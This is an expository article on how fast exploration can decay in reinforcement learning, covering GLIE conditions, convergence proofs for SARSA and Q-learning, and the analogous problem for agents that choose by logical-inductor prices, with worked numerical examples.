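# How fast exploration can vanish: convergence conditions for value estimates and for logical-inductor agents

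## Value estimates for actions an agent does not take

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn how to act from rewards. Such an agent usually starts out not knowing which actions bring high rewards. It keeps an estimate of each action's value, revises that estimate when it sees what the action led to, and chooses by comparing the estimates. The agent's choices therefore determine which estimates it can revise. This creates the exploration-exploitation trade-off. The agent can exploit what it knows by taking the action that looks best, or explore by taking another action to learn more about it. An agent studied in the theory of rational choice faces the same trade-off. It takes its estimates from a logical inductor, a formal model of beliefs about mathematics.

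An example with two buttons shows the problem. Button A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so its average reward is 0.8. Button B always gives 0.5. An agent presses each button once and uses the average reward it has seen from each as its estimate. With probability 0.2, the press of A gives nothing, and the agent estimates 0 for A and 0.5 for B. If it then always presses the button with the higher estimate, it presses B forever, because B's estimate stays at 0.5 and only another press of A could change A's estimate. It receives 0.3 less per round, on average, than it would by pressing A.

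Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe this flaw in *Greedy Strategies*, a section of their 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, where they write of the best action being "starved of data". They also mention a partial remedy, which is to start with strongly optimistic estimates so that ruling out an action takes a lot of bad evidence. If the agent starts as if each button had already paid 1 ten times, button A must fail at least ten times before the agent drops it for good, which is very unlikely but possible.

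### States, rewards and Q-values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the world moves to a next state s′. The probabilities of the rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, and the agent does not know them in advance. A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state, and it may change as the agent learns.

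Since actions have delayed effects, the agent has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. A discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, does this by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t. The value of a policy in a given state is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum if the agent takes action a in state s now and follows the policy afterwards. The optimal Q-values, written Q\*, assume the best possible behaviour afterwards, and they satisfy an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

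Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of max over b of Q\*(s′, b))

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, and b ranges over the actions available in the next state. An agent that knew Q\* could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q\* in each state, but a learning agent has only estimates of Q\*.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the role of the discount factor with three squares in a column and an exit at each end. Only entering the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0, only the final step down has any value, so an agent two squares away has no reason to prefer either direction. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top one. Moving up from the middle is worth only about 0.73, so the agent now has a reason to take the shortest route.

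In each state, a greedy policy takes the action with the highest current estimate, called the greedy action. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the simplest way to add exploration, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and takes the greedy action with probability 1 − ε. If the random pick is uniform over m actions, every action has a probability of at least ε/m, however low its estimate. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent chooses the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time. As Murphy's comparison of exploration rules shows, this is true whether the estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Ignoring the size of the gap is wasteful, but it also means that a run of unlucky results can't stop the agent from trying an action again.

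### Two ways of updating an estimate

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, study the two update rules that matter most here. In Q-learning, an agent that has taken action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′ revises its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b)]

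The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence, which is the quantity in square brackets: the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the best action in the next state. The other rule, SARSA, differs in one term:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action the agent takes in s′, whether or not it is the greedy one. The name Sarsa comes from the quantities used in the update, which are s, a, r, s′ and a′.

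Suppose that Q(s, a) is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, and that the two actions in the next state have estimates of 5 and 3. The agent explores there and takes the action with estimate 3. Q-learning still uses the higher estimate, so it moves Q(s, a) towards 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which gives 2.35. SARSA uses the estimate of the action taken, so it moves Q(s, a) towards 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which gives 2.17.

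Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, which means it can learn the value of greedy behaviour while the agent behaves in some other way. SARSA is on-policy, so it learns the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including exploration. The two methods can rank actions differently. In a small example from Singh and colleagues, with three states and a discount factor of 0.9, one route goes through a state where a wrong move loses reward. For an agent that never explores, this risky route is worth 75.8 and the safe one 74.9. For an agent that takes exploratory actions half the time, the safe route is worth 58.8 and the risky one 58.6. An on-policy learner's estimates include the reward it loses by exploring, so they can reach Q\* only if its behaviour becomes optimal in the limit.

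Under a fully greedy policy, a′ is always the action with the highest estimate, so the two rules coincide. Both also cause the trouble with the buttons, because each update changes only the estimate for the state and action the agent has just tried. Murphy traces Q-learning through the column of squares with all estimates starting at 0. In the first episode the agent steps down into the paying exit, and the estimate for that step becomes 1. Positive estimates then spread back to the middle square in the second episode and the top square in the third. The estimate for moving *up* from the lowest square, whose true value is 0.81, stays at 0 for two episodes and becomes correct in the third, when the agent first makes that move.

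Greedy learning has nevertheless done well in practice. Singh and colleagues list a world-class backgammon program and systems for scheduling space shuttle work, controlling elevators and allocating mobile phone channels, all of which learned without explicit exploration. A greedy learner can therefore find good behaviour in particular problems, but a convergence theorem has to cover every problem in a given class, including those in which the first few rewards are misleading.

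### Limits, certainty and sums

Such theorems typically conclude that the estimates converge to Q\* with probability one. A sequence of numbers converges to a value, or reaches it "in the limit", if for any margin of error, however small, the sequence eventually stays within that margin of the value. The definition doesn't limit how long this takes, so an estimate that is badly wrong for the first billion rounds can still converge.

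"With probability one" allows for exceptions that are conceivable but have probability zero. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin forever will see heads at some point with probability one. An endless run of tails is logically possible, but it has probability zero because the chance of n tails in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which falls below any positive number as n grows.

It also matters whether an infinite sum converges, meaning that its total is finite. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges because it never exceeds 1, however many terms one adds. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes every finite bound, even though its terms shrink to zero. It diverges because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the four terms from 1/5 to 1/8, the next eight terms, and so on without end. The sum grows so slowly that its first million terms add up to only about 14.4. Squaring each term gives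 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which converges to about 1.645. Multiplying every term by the same positive constant does not change whether a sum converges.

Singh and colleagues require that, for every pair of state and action, the step sizes have a divergent sum and their squares have a convergent sum. If the step sizes had a convergent sum, the estimate might not move far enough to correct a bad starting value. The condition on the squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for random fluctuations in the rewards to average out. A step size of 1/n at the n-th trial of a pair meets both conditions, and for the two buttons it makes the estimate a running average.

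The first of these conditions implicitly requires exploration. The step size for a given pair is zero on every step at which the agent does not try that pair. If the agent tries the pair only finitely many times, the sum has finitely many non-zero terms and cannot diverge, whatever formula sets their size.

### Beliefs as market prices

The agents considered so far are uncertain about the world and reduce that uncertainty by observing it. An agent can also be uncertain about something that follows from what it knows, because it has not done the computation. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, and ordinary probability theory requires anything that follows from a statement to be at least as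 probable as the statement. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

An agent's own decision can be a fact of this sort. If the agent is a computer program in a fully specified situation, its action and the outcome follow mathematically from code that it may have access to. To weigh its options, it needs sensible probabilities for statements that it could settle by computation but hasn't yet.

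*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which gives the full account with proofs, treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal mathematical language has a share that is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, a computer program assigns each sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and anyone may buy or sell shares at that price. A price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%.

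A deductive process runs in the background and produces a growing list of settled sentences. In a standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. This kind of deduction is reliable but slow, so good prices should reflect its results before it reaches them.

Prices are good if no one can make money from them. A trader is a strategy that specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day, based on the prices up to and including that day. On one day a trader might buy four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. The net cost is 2.47 dollars. The four shares will pay 4 dollars and the three will pay nothing, so the trader gains 53 cents if the conjecture is true and 1.53 dollars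 if it is false.

Garrabrant and colleagues restrict traders in two ways. First, the time a trader takes to compute its strategy for day n may grow only as fast as some polynomial in n. Older theories of rational belief required that no bookmaker at all be able to construct bets on which the reasoner is bound to lose. Only a reasoner that knew all of mathematics could meet that standard, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner does not can always construct such bets.

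The second restriction is that trades must vary continuously with prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would profit at any price. If the trader must instead move continuously from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth over time is bounded below but not above. On any given day, its possible net worths are those consistent with what the deductive process has settled by then. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever and a trader bought one share a day. Until the proof appears, the trader can lose at most 50 cents for each day so far. Once it appears, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. A sequence of prices meets the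 logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process, some computer program produces a logical inductor.

The criterion has many consequences, and their proofs tend to show that if the prices lacked some desirable property, a trader could profit from the lack. For example, the price of each sentence converges, because if it kept swinging between, say, 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, and its profits would grow without bound. However, Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the consequences they derive hold in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long convergence takes.

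### Choosing with a logical inductor

To choose between actions, an agent needs expected values as well as probabilities. Let U be the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things turn out for it. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of such a quantity on day n by averaging n prices:

Eₙ(U) = (1/n) · [Pₙ(U > 0) + Pₙ(U > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(U > (n−1)/n)]

If on day 4 the prices of "U > 0", "U > 1/4", "U > 1/2" and "U > 3/4" are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected utility is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The approximation becomes finer as the days pass.

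The agent also uses conditional prices to estimate how well things would turn out if it took a particular action. The price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. For example, if "the agent takes the ten-dollar note" has price 0.4, and "the agent takes the ten-dollar note and U > 1/2" has price 0.3, then the price of "U > 1/2" given that the agent takes the note is 0.75. Using conditional prices in the formula for expected value gives the conditional expected utility Eₙ(U | A = a), where A is the agent's action and a is one of the options. The agent computes this value for every option and takes the option with the highest. The value plays the same role as the Q-value in reinforcement learning, and an agent that always follows it is greedy in the same sense.

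Conditional bets in a logical inductor also give no feedback on actions the agent does not take. A trader who thinks the price p of φ conditional on ψ is too low can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell p shares of ψ, which costs nothing at current prices. If ψ turns out true, the trader gains 1 − p when φ is true and loses p when φ is false. If ψ turns out false, all the shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. So when ψ says that the agent takes a certain action and the agent does not take it, traders neither gain nor lose from their bets on that action's outcome, however accurately they priced it.

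Suppose an agent chooses between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note on every round, with a utility of 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. If the conditional prices value the ten at close to 0, the agent takes the five. The bets about the ten are then void, and the deductive process confirms that the five yields 0.5. The next round can begin with the same mistaken price, and a rich enough trader can hold it in place indefinitely. This can happen even if the agent has its own source code and the rules of the situation are simple arithmetic.

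Exploration breaks the deadlock in both settings, but it is harder for an agent with a logical inductor because the inductor's market also prices whether the agent will explore in the current round. For a reinforcement learner's estimates and behaviour both to become optimal, it must try every action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, while its policy becomes greedy in the limit. An agent that chooses by a logical inductor's conditional prices must also take every action infinitely often, and it must do so on rounds that cannot be predicted from the inductor's prices.

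## Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration: the two conditions and the proof

Since SARSA's estimates include the effects of exploration, a proof that they converge needs an assumption about how the agent explores, whereas a proof for Q-learning can leave this almost entirely open. Singh and colleagues published the first such proof for SARSA, under two conditions on the agent's policy:

1. Infinite exploration: the agent takes every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often.
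2. Greedy in the limit: with probability one, the policy becomes greedy in the limit with respect to the current estimates.

A policy that meets both conditions is called GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The conditions are compatible because the probability of exploring can shrink to zero while the number of exploratory actions grows without bound. For example, an epsilon-greedy agent meets both if it sets ε to 1/(2n), where n is the number of times it has visited the current state.

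### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 of Singh and colleagues concerns SARSA with a GLIE policy. It concludes that, with probability one, the estimates converge to Q\* and the policy converges to an optimal policy. It rests on these further assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor γ is below 1.
- The decision process is communicating, which means that the agent can reach every state from every other state.
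- The agent keeps its estimates in a lookup table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action.
- For each pair, the step sizes meet the two conditions described earlier: a divergent sum and a convergent sum of squares.
- The reward for each pair has a finite variance, the variance being the average squared distance from the mean.
- The agent's choice probabilities depend only on the current state, the time, the number of visits to that state and the current estimates.

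A communicating process gives the agent repeated chances to correct every entry in the table. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (Nanda and Chen, 2025) gives an example where the estimates can fail to converge without this property. Each state offers only one action, every reward is 1 and γ is 0, so every true value is 1. If the agent can leave some state for good, it updates that state's estimate only finitely often, and from some starting estimates the error never falls below a fixed positive amount.

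Without this assumption, SARSA's estimates still converge to Q\* at least for the states that the agent visits infinitely often, as Szepesvari (1998) proves in *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Optimal Sequential Decision Making*. The agent keeps trying every action in these states, so if an action could lead to any other state, the agent would visit that state infinitely often too. These states therefore have no exit and form a closed decision process of their own.

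### Splitting the error in two

The proof follows the error of each estimate, D(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q\*(s, a), and shows that it goes to zero. Subtracting Q\*(s, a) from both sides of the SARSA update gives an update for the error:

D(s, a) ← (1 − α) · D(s, a) + α · F

F = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q\*(s, a)

So each update moves the error part of the way towards F. Singh and colleagues now add and subtract the term that Q-learning would have used, which is γ times the highest estimate in the next state. This splits F into two parts, F = G + C:

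G = r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) − Q\*(s, a)

C = γ · [Q(s′, a′) − max over b of Q(s′, b)]

G is what F would be if the agent used Q-learning. C is the correction for exploration and is zero whenever a′ is a greedy action. In the earlier example, where the agent took an action with an estimate of 3 instead of 5, C is 0.9 × (3 − 5) = −1.8, which is the difference between the targets of the two rules.

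Consider G first. The average of r is R(s, a), and the Bellman equation expresses Q\*(s, a) as R(s, a) plus γ times the expected highest value of Q\* in the next state. The average rewards cancel, which leaves

average of G = γ · (expected value of [max over b of Q(s′, b) − max over b of Q\*(s′, b)])

Let d be the largest absolute error in the table. The estimate for the truly best action in s′ is at most d below its true value, so the highest estimate is at most d below the highest true value. By the same reasoning, it is at most d above. The average of G, the target for each error, is therefore at most γ · d in absolute value. Convergence proofs for Q-learning also rely on this contraction property.

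The average size of C is at most γ times the probability of a non-greedy action in the next state, times the largest gap between two estimates in the same state. With γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of a non-greedy action and a gap of 2, this bound is 0.09. Under a GLIE policy, the probability of a non-greedy action goes to zero in each state, and because there are finitely many states, it eventually becomes small in all of them at once. The average size of C therefore goes to zero, provided the gaps between estimates stay bounded.

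Singh and colleagues rule out such growth by comparing SARSA with two imaginary learners that update the same pairs in the same order. One uses the Q-learning rule, which takes the highest estimate in the next state. This is never below the estimate of the action taken, so the learner's estimates never fall below SARSA's. The other learner uses the lowest estimate in the next state, and its estimates never rise above SARSA's. Both learners converge, so their estimates stay bounded, and so do SARSA's, which lie between them.

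### From shrinking targets to convergence

Lemma 1 provides the remaining step, which is that random updates with these properties drive the error to zero. The lemma is a result in stochastic approximation, the theory of iterative methods that use noisy evidence. It applies to any finite table of numbers that follow the update for D above, if the table meets three requirements. First, the step sizes for each entry must meet the same two conditions as in the theorem. Second, the average of F, given everything that has happened so far, must have a size of at most κ · d + c, where κ is a constant below 1 and c goes to zero. Third, the variance of F can grow with the errors, but only up to a constant times (1 + d)². Every entry then converges to zero with probability one.

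Here κ is γ, and c is the bound on the average of C. A calculation that leaves out the random noise shows why the lemma works. Suppose that γ is 0.9, no error exceeds 10, and c has fallen to 0.1. The average target for each error is then at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 = 9.1. Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the bound on the errors eventually gets arbitrarily close to 9.1. The next bound is 0.9 × 9.1 + 0.1 = 8.29, and the sequence continues down towards 1, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. Once c has fallen to 0.01, the bounds fall towards 0.1 in the same way. The errors therefore go to zero as c does. The condition on the squares of the step sizes makes the noise average out.

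Earlier versions of the lemma required the contraction to hold at every step, with c equal to zero. This was enough for Q-learning, which has no C. SARSA needs the weaker requirement because an exploring agent satisfies the contraction only in the limit.

Singh and colleagues derive Lemma 1 from a proposition in a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas. Szepesvari, who also co-wrote the SARSA paper, remarks in the thesis that a similar result had appeared with an informal proof, and proves the convergence of SARSA differently. This proof splits each update into its average, given the past, and noise with an average of zero. The average part eventually behaves like Q-learning, and a separate lemma shows that the noise averages out even if its variance grows with the estimates.

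The split into G and C also works for other learning rules. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) applies it to a cautious variant of SARSA, which averages over the actions the agent might take next and gives extra weight κ to the worst of them. The correction term now depends on both exploration and κ, so it vanishes if the policy is GLIE and κ goes to zero, and the estimates converge to Q\*.

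### Where the proof fails without each condition

A fully greedy agent has no exploration term, so C is zero on every step. Since G still contracts, only the part of the proof about step sizes can fail. For the unlucky agent with the two buttons, which presses A only once, step sizes of 1/n add up to 1 for A instead of infinity, and the estimate of A's average reward stays 0.8 too low. Szepesvari notes that Q-learning's estimates still converge without any condition on exploration, but the limits can depend on chance and in general have no simple relation to Q\*.

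Trying a pair infinitely often does not guarantee that the sum of its step sizes diverges. The sum does diverge if the step size is 1/n at the n-th trial of the pair, but many implementations use a step size that depends on the total number of steps so far. If the step size is 1/t at step t, and the agent tries a pair only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it tries the pair infinitely often, but the pair's step sizes add up to only 2. The theorem rules this out by assuming a divergent sum for each pair separately.

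*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) gives the first computer-checked proof that Q-learning converges with probability one on data from an agent moving through a decision process. The proof covers an agent that follows one fixed policy throughout and uses step sizes that depend on total time. An earlier project had checked a general theorem on stochastic approximation, and its author thought that extending it to Q-learning would take little more work. Zhang points out that this work includes proving that the step sizes sum to infinity over the visits to each state-action pair, which is true under moderate assumptions but hard to formalize.

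If exploration continues at a fixed rate, the step sizes can still satisfy their conditions, but c no longer goes to zero. In the calculation above, a c that stays at 0.1 allows errors of up to 1 to persist. Suppose an action leads to a state with two exits, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the worse exit 5% of the time, so the average reward there is 0.95. With γ = 0.9, SARSA's estimate for the action leading to that state converges to 0.855, whereas Q\* is 0.9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general result: under a fixed epsilon-greedy rule, SARSA converges to the values of epsilon-greedy behaviour, and a GLIE policy restores convergence to Q\*.

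SARSA may not converge without a lookup table. When there are too many states for a table, a common substitute is linear function approximation, which computes each estimate as a weighted sum of features of the state and action. Each update changes the weights, which also changes the estimates for many pairs other than the one the agent just tried. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) explain in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* that SARSA can then "chatter", meaning that the weights stay within a bounded region but keep oscillating, even if the step sizes decay. This happens partly because an epsilon-greedy policy changes abruptly when one estimate overtakes another, so there may be no set of weights at which the updates balance out.

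Some proofs establish convergence to a single point in this setting, but they require the policy to respond only weakly to changes in the estimates. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, for a common type of smooth policy and bounded weights, this requirement can leave the agent choosing almost uniformly at random. An agent restricted in that way can't become greedy in the limit. Their own result allows the policy to respond arbitrarily strongly but guarantees convergence only to a region.

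### Values and behaviour in Q-learning

The term C never arises in Q-learning, so the estimates converge to Q\* under infinite exploration alone, given the same assumptions about the decision process and the step sizes. An agent that always chooses actions uniformly at random meets this condition and learns the optimal values, but its rewards never improve. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) shows that the greedy policy based on its estimates becomes optimal, but the agent never follows that policy.

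Nanda and Chen use a bound on how far the greedy policy's values can fall below the optimal values. If no estimate is off by more than d, the shortfall is at most 2γd/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.9, this is 18d, so errors of at most 0.01 produce a shortfall of at most 0.18.

For the learning agent's behaviour to become optimal, Q-learning needs both GLIE conditions, and Szepesvari proves that they are sufficient. Infinite exploration makes the estimates converge to Q\*. Since there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap between the value of a best action and the value of an inferior action in the same state. Once every estimate's error is below half of this gap, no inferior action can have the highest estimate, so every greedy action is optimal. The other condition, greediness in the limit, makes the probability of choosing a greedy action go to one, so the probability of choosing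 an optimal action also goes to one.

Earlier theorems about Q-learning guaranteed that the table would eventually yield a good policy, but an agent could satisfy their conditions while acting randomly the whole time it was learning. With a GLIE policy, the agent's own behaviour also approaches the optimum as it learns.

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing some reward. Suppose the agent with the two buttons knows both average rewards exactly but keeps ε at 0.1. It still presses B on 5% of rounds and loses 0.015 per round on average. Nanda and Chen study a Q-learning agent that picks uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses a smoothed form of greedy choice. Their upper bound on the average squared shortfall of its behaviour includes the term 12ε²/(1 − γ)⁴, which remains even when the estimates are perfect. The bound is often very loose. Nanda and Chen assume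 rewards between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 the squared shortfall can't exceed 400, but at ε = 0.1 this term alone is 1,200, and the bound is informative only for smaller values of ε.

### How exploration changes which action is best

Lasting exploration can also change the ranking of the actions, as in the earlier example of a safe and a risky route from Singh and colleagues. The agent chooses between the routes in a state called y, where action l starts the safe route and action r the risky one. (The printed text assigns both values for the agent without exploration to action r, but the lower one belongs to l.)

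| Agent's behaviour | Value of l in state y | Value of r in state y | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 74.9 | 75.8 | r |
| Exploratory actions 50% of the time | 58.8 | 58.6 | l |

Exploration lowers the value of r by 17.2 and the value of l by only 16.1. This difference of 1.1 exceeds r's earlier lead of 0.9, so l now has the higher value.

If the agent explores half the time, Q-learning's estimates still converge to the values in the first row, which rank r above l, although l is better for such an agent. SARSA's estimates converge to the values in the second row, which rank l above r. If exploration then fades as Theorem 1 requires, SARSA's estimates switch to ranking r above l. This switch is compatible with convergence because the theorem constrains only the limit.

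The margin in this example is tiny, but exploring can lose much more reward. The economics survey describes a standard test problem in which the shortest path to a goal runs along the edge of a cliff. An epsilon-greedy agent that follows this path occasionally falls off. Q-learning still learns to prefer the path because its estimates are for an agent that never takes a random step, whereas SARSA's estimates include the falls. Singh and colleagues make the same point about a robot that must keep exploring a dangerous environment throughout its existence. If it learns on-policy, it will tend to avoid places where exploration is risky.

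### The best policy for an agent that keeps exploring

If exploration never fades, SARSA can't be expected to reach Q\*, but it might still find the best policy available to an agent that has to explore. Singh and colleagues answer whether it does for policies that depend only on the ranking of the estimates. Such a policy takes the action with the highest estimate with probability T(1), the next with probability T(2), and so on down to T(m) for the lowest of m actions. These probabilities don't change over time, and no action has a higher probability than one ranked above it. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε is one example, with T(1) = 1 − ε + ε/m and T(i) = ε/m for all other ranks.

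The natural target for SARSA is then a set of values Q̄ that satisfies a modified Bellman equation:

Q̄(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of [T(1) · Q̄₁(s′) + T(2) · Q̄₂(s′) + … + T(m) · Q̄ₘ(s′)])

Here Q̄ᵢ(s′) is the i-th highest value in the next state. This equation averages over all the actions the agent might take, whereas the usual one uses only the highest value. If the values are 5 and 3, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the average is 4.9.

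Theorem 2 shows that SARSA's estimates converge to Q̄ under the same assumptions about the decision process, the table and the step sizes. The proof again uses Lemma 1, but it measures errors from Q̄ instead of Q\*. Because the target already accounts for exploration, there is no correction term. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their highest values in a given state differ by at most d, and so do their second-highest values and all the others. The weighted averages so formed also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ gives the contraction. The contraction also guarantees that the modified equation has exactly one solution.

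Theorem 3 shows that ranking the actions by Q̄ gives the best policy subject to the exploration. The proof constructs a second decision process in which each "action" is a complete ranking of the original actions, so three original actions give six rankings. Each ranking has the average reward and transition probabilities that result from drawing an action according to T. An optimal policy in the new process is the best way of ranking actions in the old one, and the best ranking gives the highest probability to the action with the highest value. In the example with values of 5 and 3, the reverse ranking gives an average of 3.1 instead of 4.9. The Bellman equation of the new process therefore agrees with the equation for Q̄, so both have the same solution. If every rank has a positive probability, so that the agent keeps trying every action, SARSA converges to this best restricted policy.

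The restriction to rankings matters for the proof. Under Boltzmann exploration, another common rule, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β · Q(s, a)), so it depends on the sizes of the estimates. With β = 1 and two actions, one with an estimate of 0, raising the other estimate from 2 to 3 raises the average over the agent's choices from about 1.76 to about 2.86. The average changes by about 1.1, more than the change of 1 in the table, so the step that gave the contraction no longer holds. Singh and colleagues conjecture that their result fails for Boltzmann exploration with a fixed β, because related algorithms have no unique set of values to converge to.

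Q-learning can also take lasting exploration into account with a changed update rule. Szepesvari credits G. H. John with a version for epsilon-greedy agents that replaces the highest estimate in the next state with (1 − ε) times the highest estimate plus ε times the average of all estimates there. For estimates of 5 and 3 and ε = 0.1, this again gives 4.9. John found that this version performed better during learning than standard Q-learning in some domains where the agent kept exploring. Szepesvari proves that it converges to the optimal values for such an agent.

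The usual reason for exploring forever is to stay able to adapt when the world changes. An agent whose exploration decays can still come to behave optimally, but it becomes slower to notice changes. However, Theorem 2 also requires the step sizes to shrink to zero. Singh and colleagues call this combination of endless exploration and shrinking step sizes "somewhat self-contradictory", because in the limit the agent still explores but can't learn from what it finds. With a step size of 1/n, the millionth trial of an action moves its estimate only a millionth of the way to the new reward. If the action's average reward changed at that point, the agent would need about another million trials to move its estimate halfway to the new average.

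A constant step size would keep the agent responsive, but it violates the condition on the squared step sizes, so the noise no longer averages out. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves a weaker form of convergence for a version of epsilon-greedy SARSA with a constant step size. The probability distribution of the estimates approaches the same limit from any starting estimates, although the estimates themselves can keep fluctuating indefinitely.

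## The fastest decay that still gives infinitely many trials

A GLIE policy must let exploration fade to become greedy, but if exploration fades too quickly, the agent may stop trying some action for good. Singh and colleagues test whether a schedule is safe by summing, over all visits to a state, the probability that the agent chooses a given action, conditional on everything that has happened so far. With probability one, the agent chooses the action infinitely often if the sum is infinite, and only finitely often if it is finite.

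### The Borel-Cantelli lemma and its extension

The test comes from the Borel-Cantelli lemma. The first half of the lemma is that if the probabilities of an infinite sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of the events happen. This is because the sum is the expected number of events that happen, which would be infinite if there were a positive probability of infinitely many happening.

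The second half states that if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then infinitely many of them happen with probability one. If the i-th event has probability pᵢ, the chance that none of the events from the k-th to the n-th happens is (1 − pₖ) · … · (1 − pₙ). Since 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this product is at most e^(−(pₖ + … + pₙ)), which goes to zero as n grows. So for every k, at least one event from the k-th onward happens with probability one, which means that infinitely many happen with probability one.

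A learning agent's choices are not independent, because the result of one trial changes the estimates and so the probabilities of later choices. Without independence the second half can fail, as it does for the greedy agent with the two buttons. With probability 0.8, the agent's first press of A pays, and it keeps pressing A as long as A's average stays above 0.5. The average stays above 0.5 forever if successes always outnumber failures. After the first success gives a lead of one, this happens with probability 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The agent therefore presses A in any later round with probability at least 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the sum of these probabilities is infinite. But with probability 0.2, the first press fails and the agent never presses A again.

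Singh and colleagues use an extended version of the lemma, from a textbook by Leo Breiman, which replaces each probability with a conditional one. With probability one:

infinitely many of the events Aᵢ happen exactly when the sum of Pr(Aᵢ | history before Aᵢ) is infinite

The sum can now differ between histories, and the lemma gives the right answer for each. If the greedy agent's first press of A fails, the conditional probability of pressing A is zero in every later round, so the sum is finite. If A's average stays above 0.5 forever, that probability is one in every later round, so the sum is infinite.

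Independence is no longer necessary, which can be shown with a running score that rises by 1 whenever an event happens and falls by the event's conditional probability at every stage. The expected change is zero whatever has happened before, as in a fair game, and no single change is larger than 1. With probability one, such a score either converges to a finite value or swings without bound in both directions. If only finitely many events happened but their conditional probabilities summed to infinity, the score would fall to minus infinity, which has probability zero.

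The test applies to a single state, and the agent must also keep returning to that state. Singh and colleagues prove that it does if the decision process is communicating and every action passes the test in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. As in Szepesvari's result for SARSA, no action then leads out of the set of states that the agent visits infinitely often. In a communicating process, every state can be reached from every other, so that set must contain all the states.

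### Exploring with probability 1/n or 1/n²

Suppose an agent explores with probability 1/n at its n-th visit to a state. The expected number of explorations is then the divergent sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which comes to about 7.5 by visit 1,000 and 14.4 by visit one million. The gaps become very long. The chance of no exploration between visit n and visit 2n is

n/(n+1) · (n+1)/(n+2) · … · (2n−1)/(2n) = 1/2

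After a million visits, the agent therefore has an even chance of not exploring during the next million. But it will eventually explore again with probability one.

Now suppose that the agent explores with probability 1/n² from the second visit on. The chance that it has not explored by visit N is

(1 − 1/4) · (1 − 1/9) · … · (1 − 1/N²) = (N + 1)/(2N)

Since 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)(n + 1)/n², most of the factors in the product cancel. The chance is 0.55 after ten visits and falls towards one half. If the agent with the two buttons follows this schedule after an unlucky first press of A, it therefore has at least an even chance of pressing B forever.

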